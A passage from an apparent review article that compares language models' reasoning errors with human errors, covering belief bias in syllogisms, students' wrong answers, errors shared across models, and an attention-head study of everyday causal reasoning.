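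Two of the weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, scored 69.8% and 68.4% overall, but Llama rejected too many conclusions and Gemma accepted too many. The table gives each model's accuracy on valid and invalid syllogisms, calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

| Model | Accuracy on valid syllogisms (%) | Accuracy on invalid syllogisms (%) | Reported belief bias (points) | Bias expected from answer preference alone (points) |
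|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43 | 100 | 28.0 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 91 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 46 | -13.7 | -25 |

*Belief bias* is the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is true rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, people may accept the argument "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines", although the conclusion doesn't follow. Poddar and colleagues measured this bias as a model's accuracy when logic and belief agree minus its accuracy when they conflict. The bias averaged 10.8 points over the 14 models and tended to be smaller in more accurate models.

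For the weaker models, much of the reported belief bias has little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms used invented words like "blargs", and the researchers grouped their conclusions with the unbelievable ones, so 64 of the 82 syllogisms in which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in which they "conflict" are. A program that rejected every conclusion would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, for an apparent belief bias of 52 points. The last column of the table shows the bias each model would have if its accuracy depended only on whether a syllogism was valid. This accounts for all of the bias in the Qwen model and most of it in Llama. Gemma's reported bias is negative, but less negative than its tendency to accept conclusions would predict, so belief probably did influence its answers in the same direction as in humans.

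Strong models can also depart from the answer key for good reasons. In traditional logic, "all unicorns are hairy animals" implies that unicorns exist, so it follows that some unicorns are hairy animals. In modern logic this doesn't follow, because the first statement is true even if there are no unicorns. Of the 24 argument forms valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic. *A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all 24 in Chinese and English. GPT-5 accepted the 15 and rejected the other nine every time. GPT-4o, an older model, also accepted most of the nine.

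Thinking mode had a similar effect. On one set of English problems, turning it on lowered the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that fit the traditional standard from 85% to 65% and raised the share that fit the modern standard from 70% to 98%. Answers from Llama and Gemma models mostly continued to fit the traditional standard at every size.

This affects the scoring of the fallacy on which people converge. The conclusion that some chemists are not artists follows only if there are bakers, and this argument form is one of the nine that GPT-5 rejects. If GPT-5 answered that nothing follows, the answer key that Eisape and colleagues used would mark it wrong. A model's error profile would then include "errors" that come from a stricter reading of "all" and resemble neither the common human mistake nor a lapse in reasoning.

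Neither of these two studies tested people on its own problems. They show that the best models no longer make most of the errors that made PaLM 2 comparable to people, but not whether the remaining errors resemble human ones. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, did test people, using arguments built on "if" and "or". They found similarities and discrepancies between people and models. They also found that both an argument's logical form and the probability of its wording help predict how models perform.

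### Wrong options that students choose

Multiple-choice tests provide a lot of human data on wrong answers, which are often far from random. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examined students' responses to a physics test on force and motion. On seven of the hardest questions, 88% to 89% of the wrong answers were the options that earlier researchers had linked to a particular misconception. A model that shared the misconception should choose those options too.

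Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested whether models favor the same wrong answers as students. They used 3,202 four-option questions from six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. For each question, they correlated the share of students who chose each wrong option with the probability the model gave it. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each question's correlation is very noisy because it rests on only three options, but the average over thousands of questions is much more stable.

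They also recorded which wrong answers the models chose. A model that picked a wrong option at random would choose the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time.

| Model | Questions answered wrongly | Chose the students' most common wrong option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 794 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,887 | 49.2 |
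| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2 |

The largest Qwen model made a quarter as many errors as the smallest, but its errors were slightly more like students' errors. The scoring method affected this similarity more than model size did. For the results in the table, models saw all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues instead scored the probability of each option's text without showing the other options, the models chose the most common wrong option only 39% to 44% of the time.

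Individual students don't always choose the most common wrong option either, so a rate of 59% may not be low. In an example Liu and colleagues use to explain their method, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options, so 46% of the students who get that question wrong pick the most common one. The study doesn't report this rate for the real questions, so it is unclear whether the models fall short of a typical student or exceed one. Calculating it would provide a human benchmark.

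Predicting which questions students find hard is easier than predicting their wrong answers. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to play students of different ability and answer 631 questions from a national mathematics test in the United States. With three Gemma models combined, the share of simulated students who got each question right correlated with the share of real students who did at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school grades. But the most common wrong answer among simulated students matched the most common one among real students on only 31% to 47% of the questions.

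Acquaye and colleagues describe those rates as modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for four options. But both answers are wrong by definition, which leaves only three options and makes chance about 33%, so some of the models did no better than guessing. Models can fail in quite different ways from students even with a correlation of 0.82 over single questions, which would be strong evidence of similarity by most standards.

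Results were similar for reading comprehension. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports a modest rank correlation of 0.315, over 502 questions, between how often real students and students simulated by language models chose each wrong option. The correlation was close to zero (0.086) for whether an option attracts mainly weaker students.

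Researchers can also ask a model which mistake students make most often. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models had moderate success at this, though only one model reached the baseline when there were four wrong options. Predicting students' mistakes is different from making them. An experienced teacher can name the usual mistake without being tempted to make it, and a model may have read about common mistakes in teaching materials.

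### Errors that models share with one another

Models resemble one another in their errors, often strongly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

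On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Shared errors like these make majority voting less effective. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly for 98.4% of the questions.

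Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, even unrelated solvers will tend to choose it. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect, because every solver who knows the right answer then makes the same "error". *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a set of estimation questions, where different models' errors had a correlation of about 0.6. It flagged 5.5% of the answers as doubtful, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

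Models can also agree because of answering habits, such as favoring certain letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When the options were reordered, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for such preferences by calculating chance agreement from how often each model chooses each wrong letter, instead of using a flat rate. This is a fairer baseline, but the study had only 46 questions, and in one comparison both models missed only 12.

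Some measures produce high correlations even when models don't share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. But the same outcome is subtracted from each model's forecast, which raises the correlation. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86. The result for the three models is therefore weak evidence that they share mistakes.

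Models that share errors with one another are poor substitutes for independent participants in comparisons with people. If 15 such models have error profiles like the human one, this may be little more evidence than one model would provide. Shared errors also matter for explaining why models make human-like errors. Models might agree with students because the same option misleads both, or they might agree mainly with one another because they learned from similar text. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure agreement between models and students, among models, and among individual students on the same questions.

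## Everyday cause and effect: a close match and its source inside the model

The strongest case so far that people and a language model share errors comes from problems about everyday events, such as whether soup gets warmer when someone turns on a stove. Studdiford and Lupyan, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted their study in June 2026 and expanded it from 25 models to 46 in an October revision. They found a model for which the problems' order of difficulty was close to the order for people, then altered the model's internal activity to find which parts of it were responsible for the match.

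### The problems and the participants

Each problem describes a situation, an event and an outcome in a few short sentences, with a word or phrase missing. The solver chooses between two options for filling the gap, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The 433 problems fall into 11 categories, eight of which appear here with people's average accuracy.

| Category | Example | Correct answer | People (%) |
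|---|---|---|---|
| Change of state | Soup is on the stove, and Ali turns the stove on | The soup gets warmer | 93 |
| Change of position | A ball is on a table, and Ali tilts the table | The ball rolls | 86 |
| No change of state | Soup is on the table, and Ali turns the stove on | The soup gets colder | 77 |
| Own viewpoint, distant | Chicago is behind Ali, who turns around | Chicago is in front of Ali | 75 |
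| Own viewpoint, near | A painting is behind Ali, who turns around | The painting is in front of Ali | 68 |
| No change of position | Ali puts a tennis ball in a floating box | The box floats | 68 |
| Compass direction, distant | Milwaukee is north of Ali, who turns around | Milwaukee is still north of Ali | 61 |
| Compass direction, near | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around | The painting is still north of Ali | 50 |

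One of the other three categories is about the relative position of two objects. The remaining two involve two people, with directions given either from a person's own viewpoint or by compass.

Every category has two framings, one with the gap in the outcome and the other with the gap in the situation or event that led to it. There are 22 combinations of category and framing, or cells. The framing can greatly affect accuracy. Only 31% of people answered that soup on the table gets colder when Ali turns on the stove. When the problem stated that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95% correctly chose the table over the stove.

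Studdiford and Lupyan recruited 162 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. The remaining 142 each solved 55 problems, which gave about 18 answers per problem and 355 per cell. The human averages are therefore quite precise for cells but rough for single problems.

*Assessing construct reliability through open-ended survey response analysis* lists inattentive workers and automated programs among Mechanical Turk's weaknesses, and notes that the quality of its data has declined. Automation is a particular worry here, because a participant who secretly used a language model would make people look more like models. Studdiford and Lupyan collected the answers in January 2025, before AI agents that can fill in surveys became common. They also looked for a separate group of participants with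 unusually model-like answers and found no sign of one. This makes widespread cheating unlikely, though the check could easily miss a few cases.

### The match across 22 cells

People averaged 71% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 87%, but neither was among the closest matches to people. The closest was Gemma-4-12b, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, which scored 61%. Its accuracy across the 22 cells had a correlation of 0.89 with people's (95% interval 0.75 to 0.95).

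The 0.89 correlation compares the share of people who chose correctly with the model's average *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive difference means that the model favors the correct answer, and a larger one means that it favors it more strongly. Because the logit difference isn't an accuracy, 0.89 is not strictly a profile correlation, and the correlation with Gemma's accuracy could be higher or lower.

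Logit differences can vary a lot even when accuracy doesn't vary at all. Gemma-3-27b, an older and larger Google model, had a logit difference of 42.75 for the soup on the stove and 26.25 for a book on a shelf that Ali bumps. In both cases the correct answer has a probability of almost 100%, so neither accuracy nor probability would distinguish the two problems. The correlation uses differences in how strongly the model prefers an answer, which would hardly ever show in the answers themselves. This can be an advantage, as it was with Llama-2-70B on the short puzzles, but users who see only the answers may find the model less human-like than they would expect from the correlation of 0.89.

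The measure also makes the most accurate models harder to compare. Studdiford and Lupyan could not obtain logits for the models they reached through a company's servers, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, so they scored those models' answers only as right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was 90% accurate and made about 43 errors in the whole test, or two per cell. The coarser scoring may account for some of its weaker match to humans.

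DeepSeek-R1 did resemble people in another respect. It tended to write longer reasoning for problems that people found harder, even after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for category, framing and Gemma-3-27b's logit difference.

### Which errors people and models share

The clearest shared error is expecting an effect where there is none. People's accuracy fell from 93% to 77% when an action no longer changed an object's state, and from 86% to 68% when it no longer changed an object's position. Gemma-3-27b's logit differences also fell in both cases. A problem that nearly everyone solves often differs by only a word or two from one that most people miss, as with "stove" and "table" in the soup example.

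Studdiford and Lupyan put more weight on the difference between near and distant objects. Turning around doesn't change whether an object is north of you, near or far, yet people scored 61% with cities and other distant places and 50% with nearby things like paintings. They suggest that people are used to thinking about cities in terms of north and south, whereas a painting makes them think of a room, where compass directions rarely matter.

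The category averages only weakly support this explanation, because the two categories also contain different questions. Several of the problems about Milwaukee involve walking towards or away from the city, but none of the listed problems about paintings involve anything similar. When the question is the same, the difference is much less clear. When the object is east of Ali and Ali then turns around, 33% of people answered correctly for Milwaukee, 31% for a painting and 36% for a box. For objects to the south, people did better with Milwaukee (64%) than with a box (38%), but for objects to the north they did worse (50% against 65%). With so few people per problem, these gaps could all be noise.

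The explanation also suggests that "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with paintings than with cities. Studdiford and Lupyan describe this pattern in their discussion, but their averages show the reverse (68% for near objects and 75% for distant ones). Gemma-3-27b also had larger logit differences for distant objects, so the people and the model still agree, but not for the reason given.

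### Single problems

The match is much looser for single problems than for categories. In the first version of the study, Gemma-3-27b had a correlation of 0.84 with people across the 11 categories, but its logit differences explained only 28% of the variance in human accuracy between problems, a correlation of about 0.53. Noise in the human answers explains only part of the drop. With 18 answers per problem and the observed spread in accuracy, the human averages have a reliability of about 0.78, so a model that predicted people's true accuracy perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.88.

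Differences between categories explain only part of the agreement on single problems. Gemma-3-27b's logit differences still helped to predict human accuracy after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for category and framing. They also report that Gemma-4-12b predicted individual participants as well as other participants did in 15 of the 22 cells. However, they based this comparison on significance tests, which can easily miss a real difference when each participant solved only two or three problems per cell on average.

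A stricter comparison used 96 further problems, made from six scenarios with 16 different nouns each. In one scenario, Ali turns on the stove while some food or drink is on the table, and only the food or drink changes between problems. People were fairly accurate when it was stew, close to chance when it was rice, and mostly wrong when it was broth. Over all 96 problems, the correlation between people and Gemma-4-12b was 0.40, so the model accounts for about 16% of the variation in human accuracy.

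Studdiford and Lupyan gave the test to another 70 people and later retested each person on the problems they had missed. A wrong answer was 3.84 times as likely the second time if the person had also been wrong the first time (95% interval 2.92 to 5.07), although the consistency varied by category. People's errors were therefore not just careless slips, and guessing was not the main cause. The repeated answers don't necessarily come from faulty reasoning, since a person who reads a problem in an unintended way will probably read it that way again.

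For a few of the shared "errors", the answer marked as correct is wrong. In one problem, Ali is holding a tennis ball, a ping-pong ball is on the floor, and the solver must choose what Ali did to bring the two closer together. The marked answer is that Ali drops the ping-pong ball, but 80% of people and Gemma-3-27b chose that he picks it up, which is plainly right. In another, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and ends up northeast of it. The marked answer is that he went west, but 73% of people sensibly chose east. Other cases are debatable, such as a problem where the intended answer is that a bowling ball is still close to Ali after he throws it. Only about 10% of people gave that answer.

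Such problems inflate the match between people and models, because both give a reasonable answer that is scored as wrong. Correcting the ping-pong problem would raise human accuracy in its cell by only about three points, so a few such problems cannot explain a correlation of 0.89. They matter more for correlations across individual problems, where each problem is a separate data point.

### Sorting attention heads by what they respond to

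To find out why models make these errors, Studdiford and Lupyan examined *attention heads*, the components within each layer of a model that pass information from some tokens to others. A head might carry information about "table" to the point where the model chooses between "warmer" and "colder". They wanted to know whether the heads behind the human-like answers respond to the relation that determines the correct answer, such as "north of", or to details that should make no difference, such as whether the object is a painting or a vase.

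Each problem has six variants. Three change the relation and therefore the correct answer, for instance by replacing "North" with "South". The other three change only the object, so the correct answer stays the same. This gives 2,730 pairs of an original problem and a variant.

They then used *activation patching*, which measures the effect of one component by giving it activations from a different input:

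1. Run the model on the original problem and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a variant and save the activations of one head.
3. Run it on the original problem again, but replace that head's activations with the saved ones.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

Suppose the logit difference for the painting north of Ali is 3. If it falls to 1 when a head receives its activations from the "South" variant, the head's abstraction score for this pair is 2. If it falls only to 2.5 with activations from the "vase" variant, the head's content score is 0.5. Averaging the two scores over all problems shows what a head mainly responds to. Studdiford and Lupyan called heads *content-sensitive* if their content score was much higher than their abstraction score, and *abstraction-sensitive* if the reverse was true.

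Patching every head for every pair would take a lot of computation, so they estimated the effects from each head's direct contribution to the final logits. This leaves out any influence a head has through later parts of the model. The estimates closely matched the effects they measured by switching off single heads.

However, the score formulas as written average positive and negative changes, which can cancel. Changing the relation should usually push the answer away from the original one, so these changes should mostly add up. But changing a painting to a vase might raise the logit difference in one problem and lower it in another, so a head that responds strongly to objects could still have a content score near zero. The group of content-sensitive heads may therefore leave out some of the heads most sensitive to content.

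Good reasoning about falling objects requires treating a glass differently from a book, so responding to the object is also not a defect in itself. It would count against an abstract rule only if the object influenced the answer in problems where it should be irrelevant, which is what the object variants test. Even there, a change in the logit difference may affect only how strongly the model prefers an answer it would have given anyway.

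### Predicting human accuracy and removing heads

Studdiford and Lupyan next tested whether the activity of each kind of head predicts which problems people get wrong. They fitted a linear formula to estimate human accuracy on each problem from a head's activations at the problem's last token. They predicted accuracy on each problem using a formula fitted to all the others.

Content-sensitive heads in Gemma-4-12b predicted human accuracy better than abstraction-sensitive ones. When the researchers used six or more heads of each type, the content-sensitive heads explained 6 to 11 percentage points more of the variance. The advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 5 points after they controlled for category, framing and simple word statistics, such as how common the word sequences are. The general pattern held in the 14 other models they examined this way. On the 96 problems with changing nouns,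 a formula that included three content-sensitive heads explained most of the variance in human accuracy, but it also included which of the six scenarios each problem came from, and this may account for much of its success.

The researchers tested whether the model uses the heads to produce its human-like answers, since a prediction like this doesn't show that it does. They removed heads by setting their output to zero, starting with the most content-sensitive or the most abstraction-sensitive and continuing up to half of all heads. For comparison, they also removed heads at random.

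Removing even a few content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the match with people. Gemma's correlation with human accuracy was then an estimated 0.21 or so lower than after removing random heads, and about 0.20 lower than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads. Across 15 models, the corresponding differences were 0.12 and 0.14. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced Gemma's match less than removing random ones.

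Removing the content-sensitive heads may reduce a model's match with people because it damages the model's performance in general. Across the 15 models, removing these heads lowered the average logit difference more than removing random heads did, which supports this explanation. But in Gemma-4-12b, the reported coefficients indicate that removing them preserved the preference for correct answers better than removing random heads did, while reducing the match with people more. General damage is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in that model.

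The choice of random heads is a weaker point, because Studdiford and Lupyan drew them from the whole model. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, and removing an early head can disturb everything that later layers compute from it. Part of the difference between the two kinds of head could therefore reflect which layers they are in. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares removing selected heads with removing random heads and with removing other heads from the same layers. In its experiment on a copying task, five heads passed both comparisons on new data, though it remained uncertain whether their effect was specific to the task.

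Setting a head to zero is also a drastic intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) warns that it can put a model into states that never occur in normal use, and that replacing the head's output with its average value only partly solves the problem. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which used the same technique, treats a large effect from removing heads completely only as evidence that the model needs them. By this standard, the results show that Gemma's match with people depends on content-sensitive heads, but not exactly what those heads compute.

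### Pattern matching in models and people

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning, in both people and models, is more consistent with pattern matching than with abstract world models. A *world model* here is an internal representation of things and the relations between them, in which a relation like "north of" works the same way whatever objects it connects. In pattern matching, the response depends on the whole situation, including logically irrelevant details. In an earlier conference abstract, *Wrong for the Right Reason?* (2025), they reported that models sometimes answer correctly for the wrong reason and make serious mistakes in human-like ways.

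Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) don't regard pattern matching as a poor substitute for reasoning. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, they gave language models sentences in which nonsense had replaced most or all of the meaningful words. A model could translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", apparently by relying on the structure that remained. If pattern matching can do this, knowing that a model is a pattern matcher doesn't help us much to predict how well it will perform.

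Independent evidence shows that content affects human reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews decades of experiments on belief bias and related effects in people, along with recent studies that found similar effects in language models. Even knowing a simple rule well doesn't guarantee correct answers. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still often mistook 798 for odd.

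But errors that depend on content don't rule out a world model. Studdiford and Lupyan mention the rival view that people do reason with such models and make mistakes because their time, memory and attention are limited. Someone might also picture the scene wrongly and then reason correctly from it. When a three-sentence story mentions a stove, a reader might naturally assume that the stove matters, picture the soup on it and conclude that the soup gets warmer. People in the retest wrote short explanations of their repeated answers, which might help to tell these possibilities apart.

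The experiments on attention heads can't show whether people use the same process as the model, because the heads were altered only in the model and nobody altered anything in a human mind. The evidence about people consists of their answers and a formula, fitted to those answers, that uses the model's activity. Such a formula could work because a head responds to something that also affects people, such as how strongly a food suggests cooking, even if people process it differently. Studdiford and Lupyan also acknowledge that they can't yet predict which changes of wording will affect the heads most. If they could, they might be able to predict which new nouns will mislead people and test this on new participants.

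Whether the conclusion extends to stronger models is also uncertain. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that stronger models do better because training taught them to form abstractions suited to the task, not because their representations are more abstract in general. This is a conjecture, because they did not examine the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2. DeepSeek has released R1's parameters, so others could repeat the patching and removal experiments on R1, which makes far fewer of these errors.

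Brain recordings, which don't depend on people's answers, give some reason to doubt that people and language models represent relations alike. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, scanned 30 people while each read 108 sentences designed to separate sentence structure from the meanings of the words. They compared activity in the brain's language regions with the representations in eight language models, and found that the models poorly captured the effect of word order. Word order tells an English reader who did what to whom, and a world model would have to keep that kind of relation separate from the objects involved. The participants were reading sentences, not solving problems, so the result doesn't directly contradict Studdiford and Lupyan. A closer test would be to scan people while they work on the soup and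 painting problems, and check whether their brain activity changes more with the object or with the relation.

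## Whether more capable models err more like people

The evidence is mixed on whether models' errors become more human as the models improve. In the reading test, larger models tended to rank the sentence types more as people do. On everyday cause and effect, however, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 matched people less closely than a model with 12 billion parameters. Either trend is plausible, because a model that gets better at predicting human writing may also pick up more of the habits that mislead people, while training it to answer correctly should remove its errors, including the human ones.

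### A theory that predicts fallacies

The main evidence that more capable models err more like people comes from *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the *erotetic theory of reasoning*, which Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas set out in 2013. The theory holds that people reason by raising questions and looking for answers to them ("erotetic" means "concerned with questions").

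Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. You then learn that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary must have an ace. This doesn't follow, because John could have a queen and another player a jack, while Sally also has a king.

According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two situations is real. The news about Sally seems to answer it, because only the first situation involves a king. They therefore drop the second situation, leaving the first, which includes Mary's ace. In the formal version, a reasoner counts how many parts of each situation match the new information and keeps only the situation with the most matches. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), an earlier paper on the theory, stresses that the same process also produces correct reasoning. People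 can avoid the fallacy by asking a further question, such as whether John might have the queen, which brings the dropped situation back. Koralus has proved that someone who asks enough such questions will reach logically correct conclusions.

The theory is precise enough for a computer program to work out which fallacy it predicts for a given problem. Richardson and colleagues randomly altered standard problems and kept those for which the theory predicts a definite but invalid conclusion. They set the resulting 383 problems in 12 invented contexts, such as an alchemist studying strange substances. They asked each model what, if anything, followed, and told it that the answer might be nothing. They counted an answer as correct if it followed logically from the premises, and as a human-like fallacy if it did not follow but the theory predicts that people would accept it.

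The 38 models ranged from a small Mistral model to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, all from early 2025 or before. Richardson and colleagues measured capability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Accuracy on these problems averaged 40.6% and ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%. More capable models were no more accurate (r = 0.004), but a larger share of their wrong answers were fallacies that the theory predicted (Spearman correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). *Humans in Humans Out*, by two of the same authors, had already found that the theory worked better for larger models, but only within OpenAI's GPT family.

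The trend is fairly weak. For 38 models, the Fisher method gives a confidence interval for the correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.61, and even this may be too narrow because many of the models belong to the same families. If accuracy stays level while the share of errors that are fallacies rises, fallacies should also become more common among all answers, but Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend of that kind. They also didn't give the 383 problems to people, so the study shows how well models' errors fit a theory of human reasoning, which may be wrong about some of these problems.

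### Reversing the premises

The order of the premises makes no logical difference, but it affects how people reason, and the erotetic theory can explain why. If you first learn that Sally has a king, you have no alternatives to discard yet, and when you then read the statement about the two situations, you keep both in mind.

Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises and counted how many of each model's fallacies became correct answers. For GPT-4.5, 68% did, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 and 20% for Google's Gemma-3-27b. The effect was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models, but it doesn't seem to grow with capability. On average, reversal removed 41% of the fallacies in the more capable half of the models and 45% in the less capable half.

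These percentages may be too high. The published test statistics match a calculation that leaves out any new fallacies caused by the reversal. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, asking the original question again would also turn some fallacies into correct answers. Repeating the questions in their original order would show how much of the effect is due to chance.

The same statistics imply that similarly capable models differed greatly in how many fallacies they produced. GPT-4.5 produced about 25 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 110. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, produced only two. A model's Chatbot Arena score is therefore a poor predictor of how often it will produce fallacies on these problems, and long reasoning may matter more.

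### Human effects at the wrong size

Results from the CogBattery study by Hou and colleagues (July 2026) are more mixed. Across its 13 tasks, the 54 open-weight models often showed effects in the same direction as people but of a different size. The Stroop effect, for example, was about seven times as large in models as in people. When the word and the colour conflicted, models answered with the word instead of the colour 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

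The nine largest models, with 27 billion parameters or more, were closer to people on some tasks and further from them on others. The last column below is calculated from the differences Hou and colleagues report.

| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict (points) | 5.1 | 37.1 | 9.4 |
| Digit span: accuracy lost when repeating digits backwards (points) | 4.7 | 41.9 | 19.8 |
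| False belief: accuracy on stories where a character is mistaken (%) | 98.3 | 77.2 | 90.5 |
| N-back: responses to ordinary non-matching items (%) | 7.1 | 32.8 | 42.2 |
| Go/no-go: responses when the right action is to hold back (%) | 21.4 | 25.4 | 0 |

Another passage in the paper implies a Stroop effect of about 14 points for the largest models. Of the 12 tasks that allow this comparison, the largest models were closer to people than the full group of models was on seven, further away on four, and equally far on one. The models' distance from the human average, measured in standard deviations between people, did not consistently shrink as model size increased.

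The go/no-go task shows how a model can become less human by improving. People see a series of colours and must press a key for one but not the others. They press wrongly about a fifth of the time, partly because they have to respond quickly and pressing becomes a habit. The models read colour words with no time limit, and the nine largest never made this error. In the n-back task, the largest models were less human because they did worse. The earlier letters stayed visible to them, so they needed little memory, but most models still failed to compare the right letters. Only the three that wrote out their reasoning first had high accuracy.

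Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so their changes to the tasks may account for some of the differences. They also tested no closed models, and nine models are too few to establish a trend among large ones. For instance, the interval for the n-back difference runs from about 10 to 64 points.

### Which categories are hard

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reports an even stronger contrast, with much newer models. Its benchmark consists of simple questions that models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The 18 models tested include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. Four people also answered each candidate question, using only pen and paper.

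People did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on vision (84%). The models averaged 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the Spearman correlation between human and model accuracy was -0.64, with a Fisher interval of about -0.85 to -0.26. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects was among the easiest categories for people but among the hardest for models.

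The human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover the 136 that remained after Kelly and colleagues removed flawed questions and those that fewer than three of the four people had solved. Those 136 include only two logical deduction questions, compared with 12 on counting. The different sets are probably not the whole explanation, because the five models that Kelly and colleagues used while writing the questions showed the same broad order on all 315.

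How they chose the questions is a bigger concern. They kept a candidate only if at least one of those five models failed it at least once in four attempts. In categories where models are strong, such as logical deduction, the writers probably needed trickier questions to produce a failure, and those are harder for people too. Where models are weak, even a very easy question would do. This selection would push the correlation below zero even if people and models found the same categories hard in a random sample of questions. The result shows that it is easy to find questions that reverse the human order of category difficulty, but it doesn't show how common they are.

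Most of the remaining errors also had little to do with reasoning. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. Another 8% looked more human, with models giving the standard solution to a well-known puzzle whose details had changed, or accepting a false premise. People also accepted false premises. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

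### Understanding other minds

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and feel. They gave 22 models more than 8,000 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 tasks from psychology. Overall accuracy rose from about 50% for the Llama 2 models of 2023 to more than 80% for the best models of late 2025.

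Tong and colleagues measured how difficult tasks were for people by how often two annotators independently chose the same answer. On most tasks, this rate of agreement was close to the models' average accuracy. The main exceptions were tasks about what another person can see. Annotators always agreed on these, but the models averaged less than 30% accuracy, when guessing would give 25%.

Tong and colleagues also ordered six tasks by when children learn them. If models found the same tasks hard as children do, their accuracy should fall from the first task to the last. The accuracy of Qwen-7B-Chat, an early Alibaba model, mostly rose instead: 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. The rank correlation between its accuracy and the age at which children master a task is 0.94. GPT-5.1 was much more accurate, but it still did worse on a task about whether someone who has seen something knows about it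 (62%) than on recognizing hidden emotions (96%), which children learn later.

Neither comparison uses human accuracy on the same questions. Annotators can agree on a wrong answer, and agreement near 100% gives little indication of which tasks adults find harder. Children usually do these tasks with real objects or pictures, and a written description may be harder to follow. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write most of the questions, which may have affected that model's scores. Still, these limitations don't easily explain why models do little better than guessing on questions where two people always agree.

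### Why the studies disagree

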